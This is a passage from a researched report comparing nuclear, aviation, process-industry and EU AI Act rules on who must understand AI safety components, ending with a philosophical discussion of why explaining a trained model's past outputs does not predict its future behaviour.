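The exceptions matter for the fuel temperature example, because a neural network that has learned only from past results would not satisfy the rules on emergency core cooling, however accurate it was. The question about training seems easier to answer than the institute suggests, at least where operators may have to take over, because an operator who has never practised with a control is unlikely to use it well in an emergency.

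None of the eight categories concerns explaining an AI system's outputs. The institute paid more attention to fail-safe design. In its view, a system should detect anomalous outputs and inputs very different from its development data, and stop errors from spreading.

The NRC has since been deciding what kind of guidance to write. In February 2025, Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reported that the agency was looking at more concise requirements for AI, even though its data scientist Matt Dennis considered the existing regulations fairly flexible. That September, Dennis's *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (2025) presented an NRC working group's views on nine options. The group preferred guidance documents, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide on AI. Its four least preferred options included new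 rulemaking, doing nothing, and relying on the AI standards of professional societies. The group recommended starting with specific uses, such as online monitoring of equipment.

Dennis also acknowledged that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers both find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. This was still a problem in May 2026, when the NRC was looking for a contractor to draft a framework for assessing AI, according to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* (2026). The contractor would also list current and planned uses of AI and compare AI's cybersecurity risks with the NRC's existing cybersecurity guide.

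Some NRC web pages now use "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". The change follows the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order of 29 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that agencies must use the new term in websites, reports and policy documents, but need not revise earlier regulations. The order defines SI as the technologies that the statutory definition of AI already covers, and NRC's web page *Artificial Intelligence* confirms that the two terms refer to the same systems. An "SI" component in an American nuclear document can therefore be a small model that estimates water flow, and the change of name does not alter a licensee's duties.

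### The paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) is a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's ONR and the US NRC. The regulators state in a disclaimer at the front that the paper is neither requirements nor guidance, and that if one of them accepts a certain use of AI, the others will not necessarily accept a similar one. The paper is still evidence of what the three agencies agree on.

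The regulators sort uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how independently the AI acts:

| | A person decides, with help from the AI | The AI decides, with a person supervising or little human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: there is time to check the output before anyone acts on it. Example: AI that helps to design or maintain safety systems | Region 4: there may be no time to check. Example: AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |
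| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1: the licensee may have more flexibility | Region 2: people may have less time to intervene, and the licensee must keep the model's performance from degrading |

In region 3, the licensee needs a robust process for verifying outputs, because an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety. In region 4, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the harm when it doesn't. The regulators do not claim that the grid can measure risk.

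The weld model would probably belong in region 3. A missed crack could have serious consequences, but a radiographer has plenty of time to check each film before the weld enters service. The contractor's proposal to have radiographers check only a sample of the cleared films would give up most of this advantage. Placement in the grid depends on whether people *can* check an output in time, so a licensee would also have to show that they will.

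Licensees can also easily put a system in the wrong region. The regulators give the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. If the turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, the reactor will also shut down more often, which puts extra demand on the systems that protect it. The risk looks low because the turbine is not a safety system. To notice the problem, the licensee's engineers need to understand how the turbine affects the reactor, and knowledge of the AI would help little.

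The regulators write that it is not currently feasible to interpret transparently how an AI system's output relates to its inputs, and that the causes of a failure are therefore likely to be hard to find. They say the licensee should understand how the system may fail and how uncertain its performance is, but they do not ask the licensee to explain individual outputs. If other components limit the possible outputs, as in the heat-balance example, the licensee may be able to eliminate the consequences of an unexpected failure. The regulators also suggest dividing an AI system into smaller modules with well-defined functions, because the behaviour of a single large model is hard to explain or diagnose.

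The regulators also state that no method can currently quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the test of the weld classifier did yield an error rate for similar films. The statement is more convincing for the very low failure rates that protection systems need and for conditions that the test data did not cover. For these uses, the regulators expect confidence to come mainly from the system around the AI, and they give this as their reason for limiting its outputs and adding independent layers of protection.

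Their discussion of human factors starts from what reactor operators know now. Operators can memorise the logic of a control circuit and readily notice when it behaves unexpectedly. They can't do this with a black box, so they may second-guess a system that is right or trust one that is wrong. The regulators recommend deciding how much each operator needs to know about the system, and how operators will notice that they have to intervene. Training may need to cover:

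- ways to identify a failure of the AI;
- procedures for correcting the AI or taking control from it;
- procedures for putting the AI back into service afterwards.

The regulators would also consider keeping minimum qualifications for people whose jobs AI now supports. This fits Adelard's advice that operators should, in a sense, be able to do the task themselves.

They want the licensee to document, in a form that users, developers and regulators can all understand, why the AI system is safe. The documentation should describe what the AI is for, which tasks it has taken over from people, how people interact with it, and whether they can intervene. Much of the rest is similar to documentation for ordinary software, such as test procedures and user guides.

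### Canada and the International Atomic Energy Agency

Canada's General Nuclear Safety and Control Regulations require licensees to have enough qualified workers and to train them. The CNSC also publishes more detailed regulatory documents, for example on reactor design, which bind a licensee when its licence refers to them. As in Britain and the United States, the licensee must apply these general texts to AI.

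The CNSC became concerned that the industry's interest in AI was growing faster than the regulator's ability to set requirements. Companies wanted to replace parts only when an AI system indicated the need, which could save a lot of money but was hard for the regulator to assess. This concern led to *A Study for the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission on Artificial Intelligence Applications*, which the engineering company Candu Energy delivered in March 2023. *Disruptive, Innovative and Emerging Technology and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission* (Lee, 2023) summarised the study's main points for an American audience. According to this summary, regulators should evaluate AI in the same way as any other technology, and should look at how it interacts with its environment and how much the application matters for safety.

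A practical advantage of this approach is that engineers can observe how a model interacts with a plant even if they can't follow its calculations. But they observe it only in the conditions that occur during the assessment. They need a reason to expect similar behaviour in other conditions, and the main points Lee presented do not include one.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (NR-T-1.26) in September 2025. Lee described the CNSC as leading a chapter of an IAEA publication on deploying AI, and that publication appears to have become this report. The report belongs to a series on nuclear energy technology, which is separate from the agency's safety standards. It contains expert opinion and does not represent a consensus of the member states. The IAEA planned to address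 the safety implications of AI in another document.

The IAEA goes further on explainability than the three regulators do. It calls explainability "critical" and expects developers to choose a technique that is explainable enough for its use. It says that deep neural networks are often more accurate than decision trees and linear regression but harder to understand, and that explainability usually takes priority over accuracy in safety-critical applications such as nuclear plants.

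The IAEA's discussion of explainability gives no example of a plant that chose a simpler model because it was easier to explain, and that choice is not obviously right. If a simple model misses 10% of cracks and a neural network misses 3%, a licensee that picks the simple one needs to show that being able to explain it will prevent more harm than the extra missed cracks cause. In some uses, the trade-off may be smaller than the IAEA suggests, since linear regression may be nearly as accurate as a neural network for an estimate based on a few sensors.

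The IAEA also warns that if a licensee's safety argument relies on a tool that explains a model's outputs, the licensee should understand how the tool works and what its results imply about the model's performance. This would apply to the pixel map of the weld film.

The IAEA expects operators to be trained to know what to monitor, when to step in and what to do then. They should also understand the physical process well enough to judge whether the AI is working properly. It points out that an operator who accepts every recommendation is not serving as a backstop. A licensee may start by having the AI only make recommendations and give it more autonomy as experience grows, but the licensee should specify in advance how to measure success at each stage.

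The IAEA also wants licensees to look at the equipment around the AI. A sensor that used to matter little may become important once a safety-significant model relies on it, and the licensee should then reassess the sensor's safety classification. This would apply to the extra sensors in the heat-balance example.

The IAEA's advice on retraining is less convincing. The agency thinks that retraining a model should not affect the basis on which the regulator licensed the plant, unless it significantly changes the model's functions or its effect on safety. But the licensee will know whether the change is significant only after testing the retrained model.

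### Where the approaches differ

The US rules are the most specific about who must know what. The NRC can examine operators on failure modes, independent reviewers must check a design, and engineers must answer set questions about a change. But none of these rules requires anyone to explain why a model gave a particular output. The nearest equivalent is that a few analyses must use physics-based models, which largely rules out using a model that learns only from data for those analyses.

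In Britain, ONR requires explainability in proportion to the safety claim. For a critical function, this could require more than the American rules do, but ONR hasn't defined how much explainability is needed. The CNSC's approach depends more on how the AI behaves in its surroundings. The IAEA most strongly favours choosing a model that people can understand, though its advice is not binding.

In the heat-balance example, if the licensee limited the network's effect on the displayed power, each regulator would mainly want evidence that the limit works, and the network itself could remain largely unexplained. If the operators relied on the network alone, an American licensee would probably need a licence amendment, and a British one would have to explain the network more fully. A Canadian licensee would have to show that the network behaves well in the plant and that its errors are tolerable.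 Anyone following the IAEA's advice might choose a simpler model instead.

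## What aviation, process industry and EU rules require

A nuclear licensee is responsible for the whole plant, so nuclear regulators expect it to have most of the understanding of its AI components. In aviation, the company that designs an aircraft, the airline that flies it and the pilots each need to understand something different about an AI component. The European Union's AI Act similarly divides this understanding between the company that supplies an AI system and the one that uses it. Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, are closer to the nuclear model.

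### Two audiences for explanations in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which contains its most detailed account of explainability. The paper is not binding, but it lists objectives that a company applying for approval should meet, and EASA intends to base formal rules on them.

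EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability by audience. "Development and post-operations explainability" is for the engineers who develop the system, the authorities who certify it, and the maintenance staff and accident investigators who later analyse what it did. They want a very detailed view of how the system works inside. "Operational explainability" is for people who use the system at work, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who need explanations that suit their current task.

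Both sides of the split concern past and future behaviour. On one side, developers want to find the conditions in which a model will perform badly, and investigators want to know what it did before a crash. On the other, EASA lists both understanding the AI's actions and anticipating its behaviour among the purposes of explanations for the crew.

How much the crew needs depends on what the AI does:

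- At Level 1A, the AI adds information, for example by highlighting other aircraft. The existing rules for flight-deck design are enough.
- At Level 1B, it helps the crew to decide, for example by recommending a diversion airport. The crew needs explanations to use its advice.
- At Level 2, it takes decisions or actions while people oversee it. The crew needs explanations to work with it.
- At Level 3A, people step in only when necessary, and need enough information to override it. At Level 3B, nobody uses the system in operation, so nobody needs an operational explanation.

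EASA expects developers and investigators to need explanations at every level, with the depth depending mainly on how critical the system is. They would therefore still need explanations even if the aircraft had no pilot to receive them.

### What developers have to show

EASA puts evidence of performance before explanation. It uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned work by which a developer shows that it has found and corrected errors in the training process, and that the model performs well enough on data not used in training. EASA considers explainability impractical without this assurance, so a developer with a convincing account of how its model works would still need the test results.

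The developer then identifies everyone other than the end users who needs explanations, and records their roles and expected expertise. The explanations should at least help these people to link inputs to outputs, find any remaining bias and check for unintended behaviour. EASA accepts two types of method:

- Some methods explain the model as a whole. An engineer can, for example, generate the image that most strongly activates one part of a network, which gives an idea of the pattern that part responds to.
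- Other methods explain a single output. One is a pixel map like the one for the weld film.

One of EASA's use cases is detecting damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts, so both types could apply to a model much like the weld model. But EASA offers these methods only as illustrations, most of them for image networks, and expects research to produce better practice. An applicant can't yet be sure which explanation EASA would accept as sufficient.

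EASA's objectives for checks in operation are more definite. The system should indicate its confidence in each output. It should also monitor whether its inputs stay inside the approved operating envelope, which EASA calls the operational design domain, and whether its outputs and confidence stay within their specified limits. Input monitoring should cover the distribution of values as well as their range, because an airspeed and an altitude can each be normal even if the training data rarely contained that combination.

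These checks assess whether the test evidence applies to the present flight, which an explanation of a single output cannot show. They also need repeating when circumstances change. If a company moves an approved model to a new installation, EASA expects it to revisit the explanation methods and the monitors, even if the audience and its needs stay the same.

EASA accepts that some models will stay partly opaque. If an applicant can't fully meet the objectives on explainability or learning assurance, it may add protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup. But it can't use this protection to make up for an incomplete safety assessment.

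### What investigators need from the recordings

An explanation after an accident depends on what somebody recorded beforehand. EASA describes three uses for the data, each with a different user:

- The airline monitors whether crews are using the system safely, for example through the flight-data programme that some large aeroplanes already require.
- The company that obtained the approval looks for departures from expected behaviour across daily operations. These include a gradual shift in the inputs away from the conditions assumed in the design.
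- Official accident investigators reconstruct what happened, in order to prevent a repetition rather than to assign blame.

Investigators should be able to use the data to accurately reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. They should also be able to identify when cooperation between the crew and the AI broke down, which may require recording voices or images of what the crew did at the controls. Memory on board an aircraft has to survive a crash and keep its data for long periods without power.

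EASA doesn't ask for a record of every calculation inside the network. This omission matters less for a static model, because investigators who have the inputs and the exact version of the model can run it again. They could also change one input, such as a faulty airspeed reading, to see whether the output changes. If the model kept learning in service, they would first have to recover the parameters it had at the moment of the accident.

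Rerunning the model shows what it would do with those inputs, but it may not show why training produced that behaviour. To find that out, investigators would probably need the developer's training records.

### What pilots need in flight

One of EASA's examples for Level 1B is an assistant that suggests the best diversion. Suppose a passenger has a heart attack and the assistant recommends an airport 20 minutes further away than the nearest one. By EASA's standard, an explanation is relevant if the pilot can use it to judge whether the recommendation is appropriate. It might include:

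- the goal, such as reaching a hospital as soon as possible after landing;
- the circumstances the assistant took into account, such as crosswind and runway length;
- the source of its data, such as which weather report it used;
- any trade-off it made, for instance between time and fuel.

A pilot who sees that the assistant relied on an old weather report has good reason to check the nearer airport again, but a list of the network's most active parameters would give the pilot nothing to check.

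EASA also recognises that reading an explanation takes effort. In an emergency, the pilot may not read a long explanation, but may not understand one that is too short. The designer therefore has to match the amount of detail to the task, the time available and the user's expertise, and the pilot should be able to ask for more. Timing also matters. For example, the crew should know before an AI system lowers the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft performs. If there is no time to read anything, the explanation can come afterwards.

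Pilots also get part of the explanation in training, where they learn how the system works so that they can interpret its behaviour later. EASA calls this "latent explainability". If pilots learn in training that the diversion assistant ignores the length of the queue at the destination, the assistant doesn't need to repeat this on every flight. Their training should also include procedures for when a monitor reports unfamiliar inputs or low confidence. This training probably helps pilots predict the system's behaviour more than any message on the screen, because they learn in advance where the system is weak.

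In its objectives for the crew, EASA expects the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid, but suggests no method for doing so. An assistant could display "shorter transfer to hospital" as the reason for its ranking when a different factor determined it, and the pilot would have little chance of noticing. The pilot could still check displayed facts such as the wind, which is a reason to prefer explanations made of facts that the crew can verify elsewhere.

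EASA doesn't treat trust as a sufficient goal. As it notes, an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not increase the user's trust, though the warning is useful.

### How manufacturer, airline and pilot divide the knowledge

EASA addresses most of its objectives to the applicant, usually the company that designs the system or the aircraft. Suppliers may do some of the work, but the applicant remains responsible for meeting the objectives. For the diversion assistant, the division would look roughly like this:

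| Who | What they need to understand | Where the knowledge comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Training data, operating envelope, errors, and how inputs affect outputs | Tests, explanation methods and data from service |
| Airline | How its crews use the assistant, whether its performance is changing, and the effect of the airline's own settings | The manufacturer's documents and flight data |
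| Pilot | Purpose and limits of the assistant, the basis of a recommendation, and what to do after a warning | Training, procedures and explanations in flight |
| Accident investigator | What the assistant received and produced, and how the crew responded | Recordings, the stored model and development records |

The airline is the nearest equivalent of a nuclear licensee, but it has less to explain. It monitors the assistant in use and trains its pilots, while the manufacturer has to justify the model. This division is practical because the manufacturer can collect data from every airline that flies the same aircraft, and may see a rare error several times before any single airline sees it once. Most nuclear plants are not part of a fleet that large.

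The division depends on each party passing on what the next one needs to know. If an airline changes the assistant's settings to give more weight to fuel costs, EASA suggests that pilots could be told before they fly. A manufacturer can omit information from the start, as Boeing did when it left a flight-control function out of the pilots' manuals for the 737 MAX.

Aviation authorities need knowledge too. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and what they can review directly. It also suggests they ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions, because placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

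### What EASA's proposals of 2025 and 2026 keep

EASA published its first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act. A second proposal is meant to connect these to existing aviation regulations. The regulations listed in the project's terms of reference include those for aircrew and for air traffic controllers' licences, so the project could eventually change what pilots and controllers have to learn.

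The proposal keeps explainability for the crew. According to EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, explainability is meant to ensure that operators understand the system's limitations and can intervene safely. Organisations would also have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records for investigations.

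EASA proposes two restrictions that reduce how much anyone has to understand about an AI system. The first would bar models from learning during operation in certified environments, so any update would be a controlled, documented change. The second would initially limit how critical an AI system may be. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on the drone-rules blog 120magl, reports that the specifications exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and cover only Levels 1 and 2. If so, EASA would not yet have to decide how much explanation a highly critical function needs, a question ONR left open.

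In June 2026, EASA released a third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), this issue extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent, and to other techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, dates this phase of exploration and rulemaking to 2024–2027, so the final rules may still differ from the proposals.

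The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. The association has a strong point, because pilots can't supervise a system if they don't know when it stops being reliable. But taken literally, its rule would exclude many deep neural networks even where a pilot can easily check the output, for example by looking out of the window at an aircraft the system has highlighted. EASA's approach seems better suited to such cases because it allows monitors and backups to make up for some opacity.

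Under EASA's approach, an AI tool that an organisation uses on the ground may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. ONR's policy separates the two uses of the weld model in much the same way.

Britain left EASA after Brexit, but its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has drawn on EASA's framework. The CAA judges in its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* that the current certification specifications for smaller aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning. The US nuclear regulator viewed its own rules more favourably.

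### The US Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a strategy rather than a set of certification requirements. The FAA wants to introduce AI in steps, starting where the risk is low, and to work within the existing safety system as far as possible. It distinguishes static models, which it calls "learned" AI, from continuously "learning" AI, and expects the two to need different assurance methods. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because this can obscure who is responsible for it.

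The FAA intends to rely on industry standards. At an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) introduced a planned guideline for developing and assuring aircraft equipment that contains machine learning. The joint committee responsible for the guideline was formed in 2019 and includes authorities, companies and universities. The NRC's working group, by contrast, was reluctant to rely on such standards.

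An existing American rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, covers equipment that the crews of large aeroplanes use. It requires the behaviour that matters to the crew to be "predictable and unambiguous", and the equipment must let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. EASA considers the European specification of the same number a valid starting point for Level 1 systems.

The rule concerns what the crew can see the equipment do, so a manufacturer might meet it without explaining the network. For example, the manufacturer could design the diversion assistant so that it only ranks airports and never changes the flight plan. The pilots could then predict what kind of output the assistant will give, though not which airport it will rank first. Whether this is enough would depend on how much they rely on the ranking.

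### Process plants

Refineries and chemical plants use automatic systems to close valves or stop reactions before a dangerous condition develops. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for such systems, engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4 according to how reliable it must be. For functions that act only occasionally, level 1 means a probability of failure on demand between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and each further level is ten times stricter.

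The 2010 edition of the standard lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of software design techniques and marks it as not recommended for levels 2 to 4. The entry concerns using AI to correct faults in a running system and does not specifically address a trained model that performs a safety function, although people sometimes read it as a ban on AI. A developer who uses a technique that is not recommended has to justify the choice. In practice, the rest of the standard is a bigger obstacle for a trained model, because developers must trace requirements through design and code, which raises the problem described earlier for British nuclear software.

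The standard also requires everyone with responsibilities for a safety system to be competent to carry them out. The factors to consider include their knowledge of the application and the technology, the consequences of a failure and the novelty of the design. A plant would therefore need more competence from its staff for a trained model than for a familiar pressure switch, but the standard does not specify what they should know about machine learning.

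ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report of 2024 on functional safety and AI, fills part of this gap. It contains guidance rather than requirements, and sorts AI technologies into three classes:

- Class I: developers can build and review the technology with existing functional safety standards. A short decision tree, in which engineers can read every rule, might qualify.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify the properties the technology needs and find additional methods for showing that it has them. An image classifier with a narrow task and extensive tests might belong here.
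- Class III: developers cannot identify suitable properties together with methods for showing them.

A technology's class depends on whether engineers can provide assurance for it, and explaining individual outputs is only one way to contribute to that assurance. The same technology could move from Class III to Class II if researchers found a convincing way to test it.

The report also classifies AI by its use. The most demanding use is inside a safety system that can act on the AI's output. A less obvious case is AI that can indirectly affect a safety function without having one itself, like the turbine maintenance system in the nuclear regulators' example.

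Process-safety regulators have mostly applied their general law to AI. Britain's Health and Safety Executive expects organisations to assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety, and to reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, enforces rules requiring companies to ensure that staff are competent for their work and able to handle hazardous situations. Whether or not those rules mention AI, a control-room operator who relies on an AI model would need to be able to cope when it fails. In both countries, companies must work out the details themselves, much as British nuclear licensees do.

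### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. If a gas company buys a model that watches pipeline pressure and closes a valve when it detects a leak, the vendor is normally the provider and the gas company the deployer.

The most extensive duties concern high-risk systems. These include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The leak detector would almost certainly count. A nuclear power station's safety component probably would too, although the list mentions only the supply of electricity, not its generation. Chemical works are not listed, but an AI safety component in some of their equipment, such as pressure vessels, can be high-risk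 under a separate rule for regulated products.

Three articles, as the EU adopted them in 2024, determine most of who must understand what:

- Article 13 (instructions): the provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output.
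- Article 14 (oversight): the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
- Article 26 (deployers): the deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

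For the leak detector, the vendor would have to tell the gas company how often the model misses leaks and in which conditions. The gas company would have to put someone in charge who can use this information. Article 26 doesn't require the company to know how the network computes its result, so a deployer is closer to an airline than to a nuclear licensee, which must own the safety case. A nuclear licensee in the EU would still have to satisfy its national nuclear regulator, which may expect more.

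Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer has already made based on a high-risk system's output. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, that person may have a right to have the deployer explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Someone refused a loan after an automated credit assessment could use this right.

The Act requires explanations of past decisions about people, and its requirements for infrastructure are not limited to forward-looking understanding. But the right to an explanation in Article 86 expressly excludes the safety components of critical infrastructure. If the leak detector wrongly cut off the gas and a patient's home went cold, the patient could not use Article 86 to make the gas company explain why. The article covers only the listed uses, so it also leaves out safety components that are high-risk only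 under the rule for regulated products.

Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to interpret an output after the system has given it. High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and after a serious incident the provider must report to the authorities and investigate. Such incidents include a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. So people will sometimes have to explain to a regulator what the leak detector did, but Article 86 does not give the affected customer a right to that explanation. This is similar to aviation, where recordings are for official investigators.

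Aviation comes under the Act by a different route. EASA explains that Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA's proposals respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains Articles 13 and 14 but not Articles 26 and 86. The aviation rules will therefore draw on the Act's duties on instructions and oversight, while the airline's own duties will come mainly from aviation law.

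The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The regimes side by side

In the table, "past" means accounting for what a component has already done, and "future" means knowing what it will do or where it will be unreliable.

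| Regime | Who must understand | What they must understand | Past or future behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, development and investigation (guidance) | Developers, authorities, investigators | How inputs affect outputs, the operating envelope, errors, the sequence of events before an accident | Both |
| EASA, operation (guidance) | Pilots, controllers and other users | Limits of the system, the basis of its output, what to do after a warning | Both, with training aimed at the future |
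| FAA, flight-deck rule (binding) | Manufacturer and crew | Behaviour that matters to the crew, and how to intervene | Future |
| IEC 61508 (standard) | Everyone responsible for a safety system | The application, the technology and the consequences of failure | Mainly future |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (guidance) | Developers and assessors | Which properties the AI needs and how to show that it has them | Future |
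| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 (binding from 2027 or 2028) | Provider, deployer and the people who oversee the system | Purpose, accuracy, limitations, and how to interpret and override outputs | Mainly future |
| AI Act, Article 86 (excludes critical infrastructure) | Deployer, which must explain to the affected person | The AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Past |
| UK nuclear rules, for comparison | Licensee | Hazards, the safety case, and the component in proportion to the safety claim | Both |

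## Why explaining past behaviour does not predict future behaviour

A licensee may have to explain why the weld model cleared a particular film, and it also has to show how the model will perform on future films. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether a good explanation should also provide a prediction.

### The dispute between Hempel and Scriven

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event has already happened. On their account, people explain an event by deriving it from general laws and a description of the circumstances. Suppose a water pipe burst last night. The explanation is that water expands when it freezes, that the pipe was full, closed and too weak to resist the pressure, and that the temperature fell to −10 °C. Anyone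 who had known all this yesterday evening, including the coming frost, could have predicted that the pipe would burst.

Michael Scriven argued in *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959) that we can sometimes explain an event we could not have predicted. Paresis, a brain disease, occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, but most people with untreated syphilis never develop it. A doctor can therefore explain a patient's paresis by pointing to the syphilis, but a year earlier should have predicted that the patient would not develop paresis.

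Hempel replied that syphilis alone is not an adequate explanation, because it doesn't show why this patient fell ill and most others did not. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "explain". It matters to a licensee because people offer and accept both kinds of explanation, and only Hempel's kind supports a prediction. "The model missed the crack because the film was faint" is closer to Scriven's kind if the model finds most other cracks on faint films. The explanation may be true, but nobody can use it to predict which faint crack the model will miss next.

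Hempel also described "self-evidencing" explanations, in which the event is part of the evidence for its own explanation. For example, an engineer might conclude that a film was too faint for the model when the only evidence is that the model missed the crack. Nobody had that evidence before the miss, so nobody could have used the explanation to predict it.

People can also predict without explaining. Harbour masters used tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides. Similarly, people can use a trained model's test record to forecast its behaviour without knowing how the network works.

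### Why conventional software often allows both

Suppose a program is meant to shut down a reactor when the pressure in the cooling circuit exceeds 160 bar. During an incident the pressure rises quickly and the program reacts four seconds late. Engineers read the code and find that one line averages the last ten seconds of readings, which explains the delay. This is an explanation of Hempel's kind because the engineers can also use it to predict that the program will be late whenever the pressure rises quickly, and that slow rises will cause little trouble.

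The engineers can do this because the specification states what should happen, the design shows how, and they can trace the fault to one place. The same knowledge lets them test just below and just above 160 bar without trying every value between 100 and 159, because they can see from the code that nothing special happens there. Adelard points out that this way of testing relies on knowing how control and data flow through the program.

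Large conventional programs also fail in ways that surprise their programmers, which is one reason ONR limits what a licensee may claim for any single computer-based system. But engineers who investigate such a failure can usually find the faulty lines of code, which helps them understand future failures too.

### Where the chain breaks in a trained model

The problems start with the requirements. If the training data are the real specification, nobody has a complete list of correct outputs, so nobody can list all the possible failures. Adelard adds that some tasks call for judgement and may have no single correct answer. For example, two experienced radiographers can disagree about whether a thin line on a film is a crack or a scratch. In such cases, the licensee has to decide whether the model was wrong before it can explain why.

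A system can also meet its requirements in a way nobody expected. Adelard gives the example of an autonomous system whose planned sequence of actions starts with a step so unconventional that operators mistake it for a fault and intervene.

Examining the design doesn't help much either. A trained network contains nothing like the line of code that averaged the pressure readings. According to Adelard, it is often very difficult or meaningless to attribute a failure to a specific part of the model or to particular numbers inside it. Even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result. If a contractor retrained the weld model on the same films in a different order, the new model might well miss different cracks.

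Engineers can still explain an error by its likely origin, such as too few examples of cracks at the edge of the weld in the training data. This suggests what data to collect next. But such shortages only tend to cause errors, and in Adelard's view nobody can currently predict how changing the data will alter a model's behaviour, except in the simplest models.

Finally, testers of a trained model don't know which inputs to test. Testing near the limits works for the pressure program because its behaviour between them is predictable. A trained model's output varies too irregularly for this, and researchers have found defects far from the expected edge cases and from the boundaries between labels.

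Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot be as reliable as conventional software with present technology, and that the obstacles are "effectively insurmountable" for all but the simplest applications. This is convincing for the shutdown function, which conventional software already performs very reliably. It is less relevant to reading weld films, because no conventional program does that well and the realistic alternative is a radiographer who may be tired. Adelard accepts that the benefits of AI may outweigh the added risk in some uses.

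It also lists what a safety justification must cover about the model:

- its intended or expected behaviour;
- the inputs it can handle, and those on which it should be right;
- what it does with inputs outside its training data;
- every output it could possibly give;
- how its behaviour may change over time.

All five items concern what the model will do. A licensee could write most of them from test results, data records and the design of the interface, without explaining any past output. The item about unfamiliar inputs is by far the hardest, because the test results don't cover them.

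### Deterministic and still unpredictable

A static model is normally deterministic, so the same film always gets the same score. Anyone who has a film can therefore predict its score perfectly by running a copy of the model on it. But the licensee has to decide whether to use the model before most of the films exist.

According to the 2021 review for ONR, someone could in theory learn what a system will do by testing every possible input. Even at a modest 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible images has more than 2.4 million digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless noise, but nobody can list the meaningful ones.

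Engineers therefore describe how a model behaves across a group of inputs. The review gives the example of a classifier that should recognise a traffic light in 80% of images. The result for any one image is fixed, but which image comes next is a matter of chance, so it makes sense to give a deterministic program a probability of failure. That probability depends on both the model and the population of inputs, and can change when either does.

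Researchers have made classifiers mislabel images by altering the images too slightly for a person to notice. According to the review for ONR, some of the published alterations don't work in practice because image files store brightness in whole numbers, and the rounding removes the effect. Other researchers then found a way to preserve it. These alterations show that an engineer can't assume two films will get the same label just because they look the same to a radiographer. They are poor evidence that a model will fail often in ordinary use, because attackers design them on purpose.

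### An explanation that works only nearby

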